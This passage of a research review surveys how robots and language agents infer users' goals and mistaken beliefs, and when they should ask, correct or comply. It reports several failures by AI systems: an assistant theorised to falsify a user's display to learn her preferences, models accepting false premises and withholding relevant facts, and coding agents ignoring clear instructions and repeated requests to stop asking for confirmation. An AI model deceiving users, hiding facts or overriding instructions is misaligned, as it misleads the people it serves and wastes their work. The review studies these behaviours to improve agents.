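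They then let the robot car drive itself among simulated drivers based on that model, 200 times in each of six scenarios. A near miss meant the cars were less than a second from colliding at their current speeds. In the three scenarios with plenty of room, both the restricted and the unrestricted prober reached their goals significantly faster than a car that waited, and near misses stayed below 2%.

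In the three tight scenarios, the unrestricted prober was faster but had significantly more near misses than the restricted prober. At the intersection, the unrestricted prober's near-miss rate exceeded 0.35, a figure for everyday traffic that the researchers took from a 1972 report. A simple rule of always probing for the first two steps also caused many near misses. None of the cars crashed. The restricted prober's caution made it slower to learn the driver's type in these scenarios.

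The results support limiting probes, but no real person faced the probing car. The simulated drivers were based on people acting a part, none of whom was looking at a phone. p measures how often one careful person made a move, so a safe but unusual move also gets a low score. The restriction only shrinks the bonus for information, so it doesn't forbid a dangerous move that the driving reward favours.

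### Leading people to a revealing choice

A probe doesn't have to startle anyone. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, built a robot that looks for "critical decision points", situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. It scores a situation by adding up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

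M(s) = Σ over pairs of goals i, j of D( πᵢ(a | s), πⱼ(a | s) )

πᵢ(a | s) is the probability that someone with goal i takes action a in situation s, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

In one example, a person is making either a salad or a stew, which share many ingredients. The robot fetches the remaining shared ingredients, because putting something in the pan would be a guess. The person's next step is then to put the kale in the bowl or in the pan, which shows which dish they are making.

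The researchers tested this with 30 recipes and a simulated cook who took turns with the robot. The robot looked four moves ahead and preferred moves that suited many recipes and led to a revealing choice. With perfect help, a meal took 18.7 steps on average.

| Method | How the robot chooses its move | Average extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ghose and colleagues | suits many recipes and leads to a revealing choice, given all earlier steps | 0.70 |
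| Information gain, adapted from Sadigh and colleagues | changes its estimate most, with a reward for helping the likeliest recipe | 7.02 |
| Decision points without history | leads to a revealing choice, ignoring earlier steps | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation | infers the goal from past actions and helps with it | 11.0 |

The new method typically first guessed the right recipe in the first third of the task and made its last wrong guess around the middle. Ghose and colleagues think the information-gain robot did badly because it tried to become certain too quickly. In a trial with a real robot arm, the information-gain robot fetched an onion while the person was making a kale and tomato smoothie. It took seven extra steps, compared with one for the new method. But the researchers had adapted the information-gain method from driving to cooking, so the result doesn't show that it works badly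 in traffic.

They also tried the idea in hide-and-seek, where the person has a reason to conceal the goal. The robot showed itself so that the hider would flee towards a spot that would help reveal the goal, then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went. With real robots, it took 27 time steps on average to catch the hider. Random searching took 39 steps longer, and chasing the hider 24 longer. One of the researchers controlled the hider, and one also played the cook in the two trials with the arm, so these are demonstrations rather than user studies.

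The method assumes that people act rationally, make no mistakes and keep the same goal, so it cannot explain an action by a mistaken belief. If a cook reaches for the pan because she wrongly thinks the bowl is dirty, the robot will take this as evidence that she wants to make stew.

Ghose and colleagues also did not compare steering with asking. In the trials with the arm, the person described each action aloud so that the robot could follow, and asking "What are you making?" might have settled the matter at the start. The researchers left out such questions to learn how much actions alone reveal. They point out that an answer like "oatmeal" doesn't specify the toppings or the order of steps, and suggest combining speech with their method.

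In the kitchen example, Ana's reaction to seeing the glasses is revealing. The robot could see that reaction sooner by opening the cupboard door while she is still across the room. Opening the door also lets her see what is inside, so this is useful even if the robot misreads her reaction, for instance because she settles for a glass.

### How probes affect the people they test

Opening the door changes what Ana knows, and a nudge can also change a driver's attention. Feng (2026) argues in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that a vehicle that interacts with people helps shape the behaviour it observes, and that findings about attention may not carry over if the vehicle gathered its observations differently. For example, a nudge may alert a distracted driver, who then brakes. The car would record him as attentive, although he was looking at his phone a second earlier and may do so again.

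People can also learn to recognize probes. Dragan notes that someone who knows a robot is trying to learn will act differently and teach it. That helps when the two share a goal. But a driver in the next lane has his own goal, and if he finds out that robot cars back off from anyone who doesn't brake, he has a reason not to brake. Probes could then become less informative as they become more common.

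A nudge is also less transparent than a question. *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (2018) separates explicit communication, which is deliberate and unambiguous, from implicit communication, which people have to work out from context. A nudge is implicit, and it is hard to tell from the start of an ordinary lane change. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes cars changing lanes by nudging in until the others slow down. The driver may therefore not know that he is being tested, whereas Ana knows the robot is unsure when it asks what she is looking for, and she can correct it or refuse to answer.

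The car's movement can also frighten the person, but the car's planner maximizes the car's own reward, so it doesn't account for that fright unless a designer includes it in the reward.

### Hiding a fact to learn a preference

A software assistant can't nudge anyone, but it may control what a person sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether an assistant that fully shares the person's goal would ever use this control to leave her less informed. They study assistance games in which the assistant and the person may each see only part of the situation. An action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the person strictly more information.

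In their example, a woman chooses between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about the brand of CPU. The assistant doesn't know her preferences, and will later have to choose between a GPU and a CPU machine for her. Both of today's computers use CPUs, so her choice would reveal only which brand she likes. The assistant can make one of them look like a GPU machine and learn from her choice whether she prefers GPUs or CPUs.

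The right choice today is worth 1 and the right choice later is worth 10. Suppose the assistant starts at even odds about each preference. If it leaves the display alone, she gets 1 today and an average of 5 later, for a total of 6. If it interferes, she gets her favourite brand only half the time, but the later choice is certain to be right, for a total of 10.5.

She could also reveal her preference without interference by using today's choice as a code, such as picking the first machine if she prefers GPUs. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible. They say that a person acts naively if she picks the option with the best immediate reward whenever her choice doesn't affect what happens next in the world. They prove that there is a game in which every optimal pair of strategies has a person who doesn't act naively, an assistant that interferes, or both. In at least one optimal pair,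 she acts naively and the assistant interferes. This remains true if the assistant has no private information, or if it can send her any message it likes.

The result changes if the person can reply. If both sides can send each other unlimited messages, every such game has an optimal pair of strategies in which the person is naive and assumes honesty and the assistant doesn't interfere. According to the paper's abstract, the channel from the person to the assistant removes the incentive to interfere as a way of querying preferences. The theorem assumes channels in both directions because an assistant may also interfere to pass on something that only it knows. It doesn't rule out other optimal solutions in which the assistant interferes.

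The theorem also assumes that sending messages carries no penalty. Emmons and colleagues accept that asking is reasonable when the assistant has one decision to make, but say that asking every time would be cumbersome when it has many. In the example, the assistant could ask, "If one of these were a GPU machine, would you take it?" A truthful answer would give the assistant the same information as the false display, and she would still get her favourite brand today. The total would be 11 minus the penalty to her of being asked, so asking is better than interfering if that penalty is less than 0.5.

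## Language agents and users who are mistaken

*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models help users whose requests rest on a mistake. In one example, a programmer gets an error message about a missing Python package and asks a coding agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program can't find it because it runs in a different Python environment (a separate set of installed packages), so the error will come back after the reinstallation.

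The request clearly names one package and one action, so an agent that asks questions only when an instruction is ambiguous or incomplete won't ask any. But like Ana's walk to the cupboard, the request has two possible explanations. On the belief explanation, the programmer wants a working program and doesn't know about the other environment. On the preference explanation, they know about it and want a fresh copy anyway, perhaps because they suspect that some files are damaged. A coding agent can often check the computer to find out whether reinstalling will fix the error, but it still has to work out what the programmer knows.

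### Prompting models to consider what the user believes

BASIS contains 390 cases: 120 about personal preferences, 100 about education, 100 about software engineering and 70 about cultural practices. A language model wrote each case using material from an existing test. Each case includes a mistaken belief, an observation, a request that follows from the belief and the observation, and a ten-turn history of what the user did. In one cooking case, the user treats sesame paste as a stock concentrate and tries to dissolve it in boiling water to make hot-pot broth. One model suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make the paste mix with the water. Another explained that the paste is a dipping sauce.

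The tested models receive the observation and the request, but not the user's belief or the true situation. Ruan and colleagues compared two conditions. In the separate condition, a model uses three independent calls to infer the user's belief, infer the user's background and propose a solution, so nothing in the third call prompts it to consider beliefs. In the guided condition, a single call tells the model to infer both and use them in its solution. A judge model then marks each solution against a checklist. On a sample of 300 cases, its marks matched those of human experts about 83% of the time.

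The scores below are averages over the four domains, out of 100.

| Model | Separate | Guided | Guided, with ten turns of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most from guidance, 13.04 points, followed by Qwen3.8-27B with 11.61. The other four models gained between 2 and 6 points, and Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly worse on the preference cases. Extra reasoning alone did not have the same effect. When Ruan and colleagues simply told GPT-5.6 Sol to think step by step, it scored only 26.0. Giving models beliefs and backgrounds from unrelated cases lowered their scores.

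The history helped even more than the prompt. It added 31 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's guided score, probably because it shows what the user has tried and how those attempts failed. Ruan and colleagues did not run the separate condition with a history, so we can't tell how much the prompt would still add once a model has the history.

The scoring may also favour the guided condition. The instructions for writing the checklists require answers to explicitly refute any misconception. A model that fixed the right problem without mentioning the mistake could therefore lose marks, and the guided prompt makes models more likely to mention it. Models also cannot ask the user a question and get a reply, or inspect the computer, so BASIS measures how well they guess from a description.

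### Flawed instructions in real coding sessions

To find out how common such mistakes are, Ruan and colleagues had software engineers annotate 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents. The engineers judged the programmer's instruction complete and correct in 53 sessions. In the other 47, it was incomplete (24), incorrect (14) or both (9), and following it literally would not have completed the task in any of them.

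| Response | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the instruction literally | 22 | 46.8% |
| Asked for clarification but kept to the user's mistaken framing | 16 | 34.0% |
| Recognized the problem and acted on it | 9 | 19.1% |

The 19.1% figure is a rough estimate from only 47 sessions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 33%. The figure also combines different problems, since only 23 of the instructions contained something incorrect and the rest just left something out. The sample included only sessions of more than eight turns, which probably went wrong more often than shorter ones.

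Ruan and colleagues attribute 17 of the 47 flawed instructions to "personal preference / other". That label covers people whose tastes or experience led them to a false assumption, so it excludes someone who knew the facts and wanted something unusual, which is what this report means by a preference.

In the annotation, clarification alone counts as falling short, which is fair for many questions. If the agent asks "Which version should I reinstall?", the programmer will give the same answer whether or not they know about the other environment. Like asking Ana whether she wants what is in the cupboard, the question takes the user's time without correcting the mistake.

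But an agent can't always discover that the user is wrong. If the program runs on a machine the agent can't access, "Which environment does the program run in?" may be the best question it can ask. The annotators could read the whole session, including later turns that the agent had not seen when it asked. Their categories also don't clearly cover an agent that suspects a mistake and asks the user about it. If all 16 clarifications were reasonable, the share of adequate responses would be 53% instead of 19%.

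In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also analysed 100 SWE-chat sessions and found that 56% of the initial instructions left out something the task needed. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project. For the other 48%, it had to ask or wait for the user to speak up. Some of the same researchers worked on both studies, so this is not independent confirmation. The counts also depend on the sample and the annotators' standards, since Ruan and colleagues found missing requirements in only 33 of their sessions.

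Liu and colleagues then built a test, TiGanEval, from tasks in which the agent can discover everything it needs. In their running example, payments keep timing out and the user asks for a module that retries them. According to the records, most of these payments went through and only the confirmation was lost, so a simple retry charges customers twice. The agent may question the user, played by a language model, but the user doesn't know about the double charges, so the agent has to read the records to find out.

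Each of the 64 tasks has five requirements. When eight leading models received the user's partial instruction instead of a full specification, their success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. Some of this drop comes from the task design, because the partial instruction never covers more than two of the requirements. But most failures came from poor use of the evidence, such as when an agent never opened the record that would have settled the matter. Prompting models to treat the instruction as evidence instead of as a complete specification raised their scores by 16 to 34 points, though they still did worse than with full information.

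### Telling the user before they decide

An agent may find the relevant fact and still not tell the user. In an example from Li, Oh and colleagues' *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), a customer wants to cancel a garden hose from an order containing other items, but the shop can only cancel whole orders. One agent explains this, and the customer keeps the order. Another asks only for the reason for cancelling, and the customer confirms without knowing that the other items would also be cancelled.

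Li and colleagues compared failed and successful runs of the same simulated shop and airline tasks. The things most often missing from the failed runs were corrections of customers' mistaken beliefs and statements of what the rules allow. They then resumed the failed conversations from the customer's last chance to decide before the agent changed an order or booking, after adding the missing facts to the agent's message.

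In runs where the agent's first change had been wrong, this corrected it 11.7% of the time, compared with 6.1% when they only made the message longer. But it barely affected the final success rate (20.3% against 19.0%). Missing facts therefore explain some of the failures, but the agents also made other mistakes later.

A general instruction to share relevant facts before the customer decides raised GPT-4o's success rate from 57.8% to 60.6%, while DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed at about 65%. When the agents had to write private reasoning before every step, the gains were larger, at 5.3 points for GPT-4o and 3.4 for DeepSeek-V3.1. Without the instruction, this reasoning had lowered both models' success rates. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be better at telling users what they need to know.

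### When the task discourages a correction

The wording of a request can make a model less likely to correct a false premise. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, wrote 300 requests with false premises, such as one to describe the features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008 (it launched in 2012). Models usually corrected the error when given the request alone. The researchers then added details such as the user's background, an output format and an instruction not to add explanations. Models then accepted between 19% (Qwen3.5-Plus) and 90% (GPT-5.1) of the false premises they had previously corrected.

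These rates overstate how often a single request fails, because Chen and colleagues tried up to ten wordings of each request and counted the premise as accepted if any of them succeeded. In a separate comparison, which used a prompt combining all the added components, GPT-5.1 accepted 30% of the premises outright. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 4%, compared with its 31% in the main test. The tests date from early 2026, so they don't cover the latest models.

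Much of the effect comes from wording that tells the model not to comment. On average across six models, adding the user's background raised acceptance by only 0.4 points, while a mild instruction to leave out extra explanations raised it by 10 points. For GPT-5.1 with a 50-word limit, acceptance rose from 10% without such an instruction to 90% when the user asked for the answer as fact, with no caveats.

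An instruction to leave out disclaimers is a real preference, but it concerns style. Someone who gives it because they want a short text probably doesn't want a wrong date in it. An agent that says nothing about the wrong date treats a preference about wording as a preference about facts. It could keep the text both short and accurate by using the right date and mentioning the change in a few words.

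Chen and colleagues argue that the models detect the error internally but don't act on it. In Qwen3.5-9B, the internal representation of the false words and the model's measured surprise at them were nearly identical whether or not the model corrected them. But the words were the same in both cases, which could explain the similarity even if the model had not detected an error. Adding an instruction to check facts restored the correction in only about a fifth of the cases where Qwen3.5-9B had dropped it.

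Coding agents also differ in whether they tell users about a mistake. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), a simulated programmer insists on something the project's documentation contradicts. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash complied without mentioning the contradiction every time, while Claude Code, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did. The test covers only six replies per agent, so it shows large differences but can't estimate rates precisely. It has the advantage of not penalizing an agent that points out the contradiction and then does what the user wants.

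The type of mistake may also matter. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) tests how models answer questions about images when the question contains an error. It reports an average correction score of 0.56 for errors about what an object is, but only 0.15 for errors about where it is. Models often answered the main question and ignored the wrong location. The choice of substituted words could explain part of this difference. If the pattern holds more widely, Ana's mistake about the mugs is the kind models are least likely to correct.

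### From inferring a belief to acting on it

The guided condition in BASIS suggests that models can often work out what a user believes without using it in their solution. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) tested small models in a different setting, a virtual room with two agents and two boxes. One agent knew which box held a reward and had to guide or mislead the other through speech, movement, gaze and facial expressions. Explicitly instructing this agent to take the other's beliefs into account did not reliably change its behaviour.

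The two results don't necessarily conflict. Yan and colleagues tested 11 models that process images and text, none with more than 15 billion parameters, and most could not produce movements or looks that consistently indicated a direction. A model that can't signal a direction will fail this test even if it has correctly inferred the other agent's belief. BASIS requires only a written answer, which the models can produce.

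Training may help more than a prompt. Ruan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with rewards for identifying the user's belief and background and for solving the problem. Its average solution score rose by 4 points without a history and by about 9 with one. In one case, a developer blamed a failed database connection on the file paths of its security certificates and asked the model to rewrite them. The original model did so, but the trained model found that the settings never reached the database program, so rewriting the paths would not help.

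Models can also confuse what a user believes with what is true. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten open-weight models prompts of the form "I think that X. Do I think that X?" The right answer is always yes, even when X is false. For false claims introduced by "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain", the models answered correctly 48% of the time. They often erred by checking the claim instead of answering the question. Telling them not to check facts raised accuracy to 81%, and telling them to check lowered it to 37%.

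So an instruction that helps an agent find mistakes can make it worse at recording what the user thinks. The agent needs to know both the facts and what the user believes. If it knows only that the package is installed, it can't tell whether the programmer is unaware of this. Nguyen and Salim also point out that users sometimes want an assistant to note or quote what they said rather than correct it. Their test uses single multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show how much this confusion affects longer conversations.

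### Correcting, asking or complying

Suppose the agent has found the package in one environment and the program running in another. It assigns a 60% probability to the programmer being mistaken and 40% to the programmer wanting a fresh copy anyway. The values below are invented, and those for asking include a penalty of 1.

| What the agent does | Programmer is mistaken | Programmer means it | Average |
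|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstalls without comment | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Switches environments instead | 10 | −5 | 4 |
| Asks first | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Reinstalls, then mentions the other environment | 8 | 10 | 8.8 |

Silently complying and silently overriding the request are equally bad here. Asking is slightly better than complying and then reporting what the agent found. If the programmer is mistaken, reporting afterwards loses 2, because the programmer has to wait for a useless installation before switching. That loss is small enough that reporting afterwards becomes better than asking once the probability of a mistake falls below 50%.

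In general, if p is the probability that the user is mistaken and L is the loss from finding out only after the agent has complied, asking first is better than reporting afterwards when

p × L > cost of asking

Cancelling the garden hose order may be impossible to undo. If L is 20 instead of 2, the agent should ask first whenever there is more than a 5% chance that the customer doesn't know the rule. In the programmer's case, the agent should switch environments without asking only if it is more than 93% sure of a mistake.

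The question has to include whatever fact the user may be missing. A programmer will probably say yes to "Should I go ahead and reinstall it?" whether they mistakenly think the package is missing or want a fresh copy. The agent could instead say, "The package is already installed, but your program is using another environment. Should I switch it over, or do you still want a fresh copy?" This informs the programmer and asks for a preference, as the navigation assistant did when it offered the reopened road.

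An agent that overrides the user's request risks disregarding a clear instruction. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, attributes 36% of cases of misalignment between developer and agent to a failure to follow clear instructions, and only 15% to unclear or incomplete ones. Some agents ignored repeated requests to stop asking for confirmation. A developer who makes that request has told the agent that questions are disruptive, so the agent should report small discrepancies after finishing the work and ask questions only before actions that are hard to reverse.

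### The same request, made deliberately

Nearly all these tests leave out users who know the facts and mean what they say. Every BASIS case contains a mistake, so a model can treat every user as mistaken without lowering its score. Training on such cases could teach a model to treat users as mistaken when they are not.

False alarms matter because most instructions are not mistaken. In Ruan and colleagues' annotation, 23 of 100 instructions contained something incorrect. If an agent challenged 80% of the incorrect instructions and 20% of the rest, it would challenge about 18 users who were mistaken and 15 who were not, so nearly half of its challenges would be unnecessary. BASIS would credit the agent for the 18 warranted challenges but would not detect the 15 unnecessary ones.

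Some tests include paired requests, but the wording differs within each pair. *RPCBench* (2026), which tests recommendation systems, pairs a correct request with a version that contains one false premise. TiGanEval gives the agent either a partial or a full instruction for the same project. Neither test requires the agent to decide whether identical words come from a mistaken user or an informed one.

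An older computer vision study, *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (2020), comes closer to what is needed. In one version of a scene, a person who missed an earlier change reaches for the wrong cup. In another, the person saw everything and reaches for the same cup to throw it away. The system must infer whether the person holds a false belief before deciding how to help.

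Researchers could adapt BASIS in the same way, using three programmers who make the same request to reinstall but have different histories. The first history would show that the programmer had seen only the error message. The second would show that the programmer had listed their environments and found damaged files. The third would leave both explanations for the request open. A good agent would correct the first programmer, comply with the second and ask the third. Scoring all three cases would identify agents that correct everyone and agents that ask everyone.

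The tests also provide little evidence about how people react to a correction. BASIS users never reply, and language models play the users in TiGanEval and in Li and colleagues' experiments. In the experiment with the coloured balls, most people did not accept the robot's correction. Programmers may be more willing to believe a coding agent, especially if it shows them the output of a command they can run themselves. The SWE-chat sessions involve real programmers, but Ruan and colleagues did not annotate whether the programmers accepted the agent's corrections.

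## Language agents deciding whether to ask

The models in BASIS had to guess what the user had got wrong, because nobody would have answered a question. Agents in everyday use can usually ask, so they have to judge whether an answer is worth the interruption. The value of information gives a rule for this, but a language agent isn't given the explanations, probabilities and payoffs that the rule requires. Researchers have therefore had language models estimate them, and have tested the results mostly on simulated users (language models that play the person).

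### Simulating the answer first

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their method REVOIR, short for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning. It requires no training. At each turn, the agent uses a language model to do the following:

1. It lists a few things the user might mean (five in the question-answering tests).
2. It scores each meaning from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, then scales the scores to add up to 1. These serve as probabilities.
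3. It drafts a reply and estimates how good that reply would be under each meaning.
4. It drafts several questions. For each question and each meaning, it writes the answer such a user would give, updates the probabilities, and estimates how good its reply would then be.
5. If the user can correct a wrong reply, it simulates the corrections in the same way.
6. It asks the best question if doing so beats replying at once, after subtracting the costs to the user.

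One of the test questions was who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Edmund Gwenn did in the 1947 film, and Richard Attenborough played the same character in the 1994 remake. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the user means the first film and a 40% chance that they mean the second. A reply about the right film is worth 1, any other reply is worth 0, and an exchange with the user costs C. The expected results are

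reply now, no correction possible: 0.6

ask first: 1 − C

reply now, correction possible: 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − C) = 1 − 0.4C

If the first reply is final, the agent should ask whenever C is below 0.4. If the user can correct that reply, replying at once is always better, because the user has to write again only 40% of the time. REVOIR gets the 40% from a simplifying assumption that users object to every wrong reply, which makes the chance of a correction 1 minus the probability of the most likely meaning.

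### Fewer questions, similar or better results

The household test, ADAPT, gives a simulated robot cooking tasks, such as making an omelette, in a text-based kitchen with over 230 objects. The user has preferences that the robot isn't told in advance, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of these preferences the robot has satisfied by the end.

REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for users whose profiles were among the examples in its prompt, and 56% for new users. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Part of REVOIR's lead came from the example profiles. Without them it satisfied 50 to 52%, about the same as a robot that always asked, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions. The comparison with the trained model isn't perfectly matched, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues took the 44% from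 the earlier ADAPT paper and had REVOIR ask all its questions before it started cooking, which they regard as a handicap for their method.

They also tested question answering in two versions, one in which the first reply was final and one in which the user could correct it. These are the average numbers of messages per conversation with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The word budget is how many words the user is willing to read and write per message before the length counts as a burden. ReAct is a common method in which the model writes a line of reasoning and then either asks or answers.

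| Method | Questions, reply final | Questions, corrections allowed | Corrections | Total with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, small word budget | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, larger word budget | 5.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Information gain, larger word budget | 8.2 | 7.8 | 1.5 | 9.2 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 5.1 |

REVOIR asked about half as many questions when users could correct it. Its total number of exchanges, counting corrections, also fell at every budget except the smallest. Its answers were about as good as ReAct's. With corrections allowed, both scored 0.57 out of 1, about midway between a direct answer (0.49) and a model that had seen the correct answer (0.62). So the main benefit in this test was fewer interruptions. The simulations also take computation, and with final replies, REVOIR processed four to eight times as much text as ReAct.

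### More reasoning, fewer questions

More reasoning did not make ordinary agents better at deciding when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, the agent asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. The researchers suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to check whether it has understood the request.

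In one case, letting Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reason and answer directly worked better than every method that asked questions. For the Santa question, the model listed an actor for each version of the film. The scoring did not penalize length, so a list that covered every meaning did well. This resembles telling Ana where the mugs are and leaving the choice to her, and for a factual question it may be all the user needs. But a coding agent can't both reinstall a package and leave it alone, so it still has to find out which the programmer wants.

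### Stakes and the price of a question

Dong and colleagues use a similar method but restrict the agent to yes/no and multiple-choice questions, each with a fixed price. They tested it on four kinds of task:

- guessing an animal from a list of 100, where a correct guess is worth 1
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases, where a correct diagnosis is worth 10
- predicting which of three flights a user would prefer, based on five earlier choices
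- buying a product from a request with details removed

The animal-guessing and medical cases show why stakes matter. In a worked example with a penalty of 0.05 per question, the agent stopped after eight questions about the animal, when it was only 55% confident, because a correct guess was worth little. In the medical case, it was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions but kept asking, and by the thirteenth it had reached the correct diagnosis, constipation. An agent that always stopped at 90% confidence would have asked 17 questions about the animal and given the patient the wrong diagnosis.

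Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Their headline comparison combines the animal and medical tasks, and the published figures fit a score that adds up ten animal games and one diagnosis. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

| Rule for asking | Right animal | Right diagnosis | Score at 0.01 per question | Score at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
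| Stop at 90% confidence | 59% | 65% | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| Ten questions each | 60% | 78% | 12.70 | 8.30 |
| Twenty per animal, ten per diagnosis | 87% | 78% | 14.40 | 6.00 |
| Value of information | 76% | 78% | 14.14 | 9.07 |

The accuracies in the last row are for the lower penalty per question. The value-of-information agent beat the best confidence threshold by 14.14 to 11.49, but when the penalty was low, asking a fixed 20 questions per animal did slightly better. The agent may have stopped too early because it looks only one question ahead. At the higher penalty, asking 20 questions was a poor choice and the value-of-information agent scored best. Its advantage is that nobody has to find the right number of questions for each penalty in advance. The count of 18 out of 20 appears to include narrow losses, like the one at the lower penalty, as matches.

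The method's two clear losses came with Gemini 2.5 Flash, when the penalty for each question was high. At a penalty of 0.10, the method scored 1.38 and a confidence threshold scored 2.28. At 0.20, the method scored −0.96, so it would have done better not to ask at all. An agent that follows this rule with accurate probabilities should not lose on average by asking, so the model probably overestimated the value of its questions. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

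### Answers that come too late

To study missing information, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) created the 285 tasks in *LHAW* by taking complete instructions from three existing tests and deleting details or making them vague. They then ran agents on the tasks to see which changes mattered. Some made agents fail consistently, some made results vary, and some were harmless. These effects are a better guide to whether a question is needed than how vague the instruction looks, because an agent that succeeds anyway gains nothing from asking.

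When agents could question a simulated user who knew the missing details, they recovered much of the lost performance but usually not all of it. GPT-5.2 asked often and gained a lot in total but little per question, while Gemini 3 Pro seldom asked and gained more from each question. Agents also asked more when the simulated user was described as an available supervisor than when it was described as a busy executive.

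Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, used 84 of these tasks to measure when an answer still helps. They inserted the missing information at a chosen point as a message from the user, such as "By the way, I should have mentioned: the target format is CSV, not JSON". The agent could not ask for it. They express the timing as a percentage of the number of actions a fully informed agent took. Each figure below is the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

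| Missing information | Full instruction | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Data source, tool use | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Goal, code repair | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Data source, code repair | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

In the tool-use tasks, an answer about the goal kept most of its value when it arrived 10% of the way through the task, and about a quarter of it at 30%. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means after the first or second action, and the agent should check the goal before it starts. Information about the data source lost its value more gradually, perhaps because agents could find some of it by exploring.

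Gulati and colleagues also claim that an answer after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The code-repair results contradict this, since even an answer at the 90% point was better than none. The clearest support for the claim is the fall from 33% to 25% for data sources in tool use, which amounts to about two of 28 combinations of task and model. In a third set of tasks, simulated office work, timing had no reliable effect, partly because agents often failed even with full instructions.

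In a separate experiment, 300 sessions of office work, the agents could decide for themselves when to ask:

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that none of these models asks at the best time. That is plausible for goals, but they observed the questions in office tasks, while the strongest evidence for an early deadline comes from the tool-use tasks. Newer models have also replaced all three.

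An agent could have a different amount of time to correct a mistaken belief than to ask about a goal it doesn't know. If the robot needs to know whether Ana wants a mug, the answer is useful until it has fetched something, but telling her that the mugs have moved is useful only until she opens the cupboard. The programmer with the wrong environment may not discover the mistake until the error returns after the reinstallation, so the agent has more time to point it out.

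### Several agents, one person

An agent's question can also delay other agents that need the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents working for one developer. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day for a sales report, and the other needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Each agent in the paper's model can search the records for the missing fact, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

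Let p be the probability that the fact is in the records, and α the probability that a single search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = p α (1 − α)^k / [ 1 − p + p (1 − α)^k ]

If there is a 60% chance that the fact is there (p = 0.6) and a 50% chance that a search finds it if it is (α = 0.5), the first search has a 30% chance of success. If each search fails, the chance for the next one falls to 21%, then 14%, then 8%. Each failure makes it more likely that the fact isn't there, so the agent should eventually stop looking. An agent with nothing else to do should ask after a certain number of failed searches. That number is higher the more a notification disturbs the person.

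An agent that still has other work should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one. An idle agent loses time while it waits for a reply, so it may as well search first. A busy agent can work while it waits, but searching would delay that work. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, one extra unit of work raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. The agent can also keep searching after asking and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. So asking few questions is not a reliable sign that an agent uses a person's time well.

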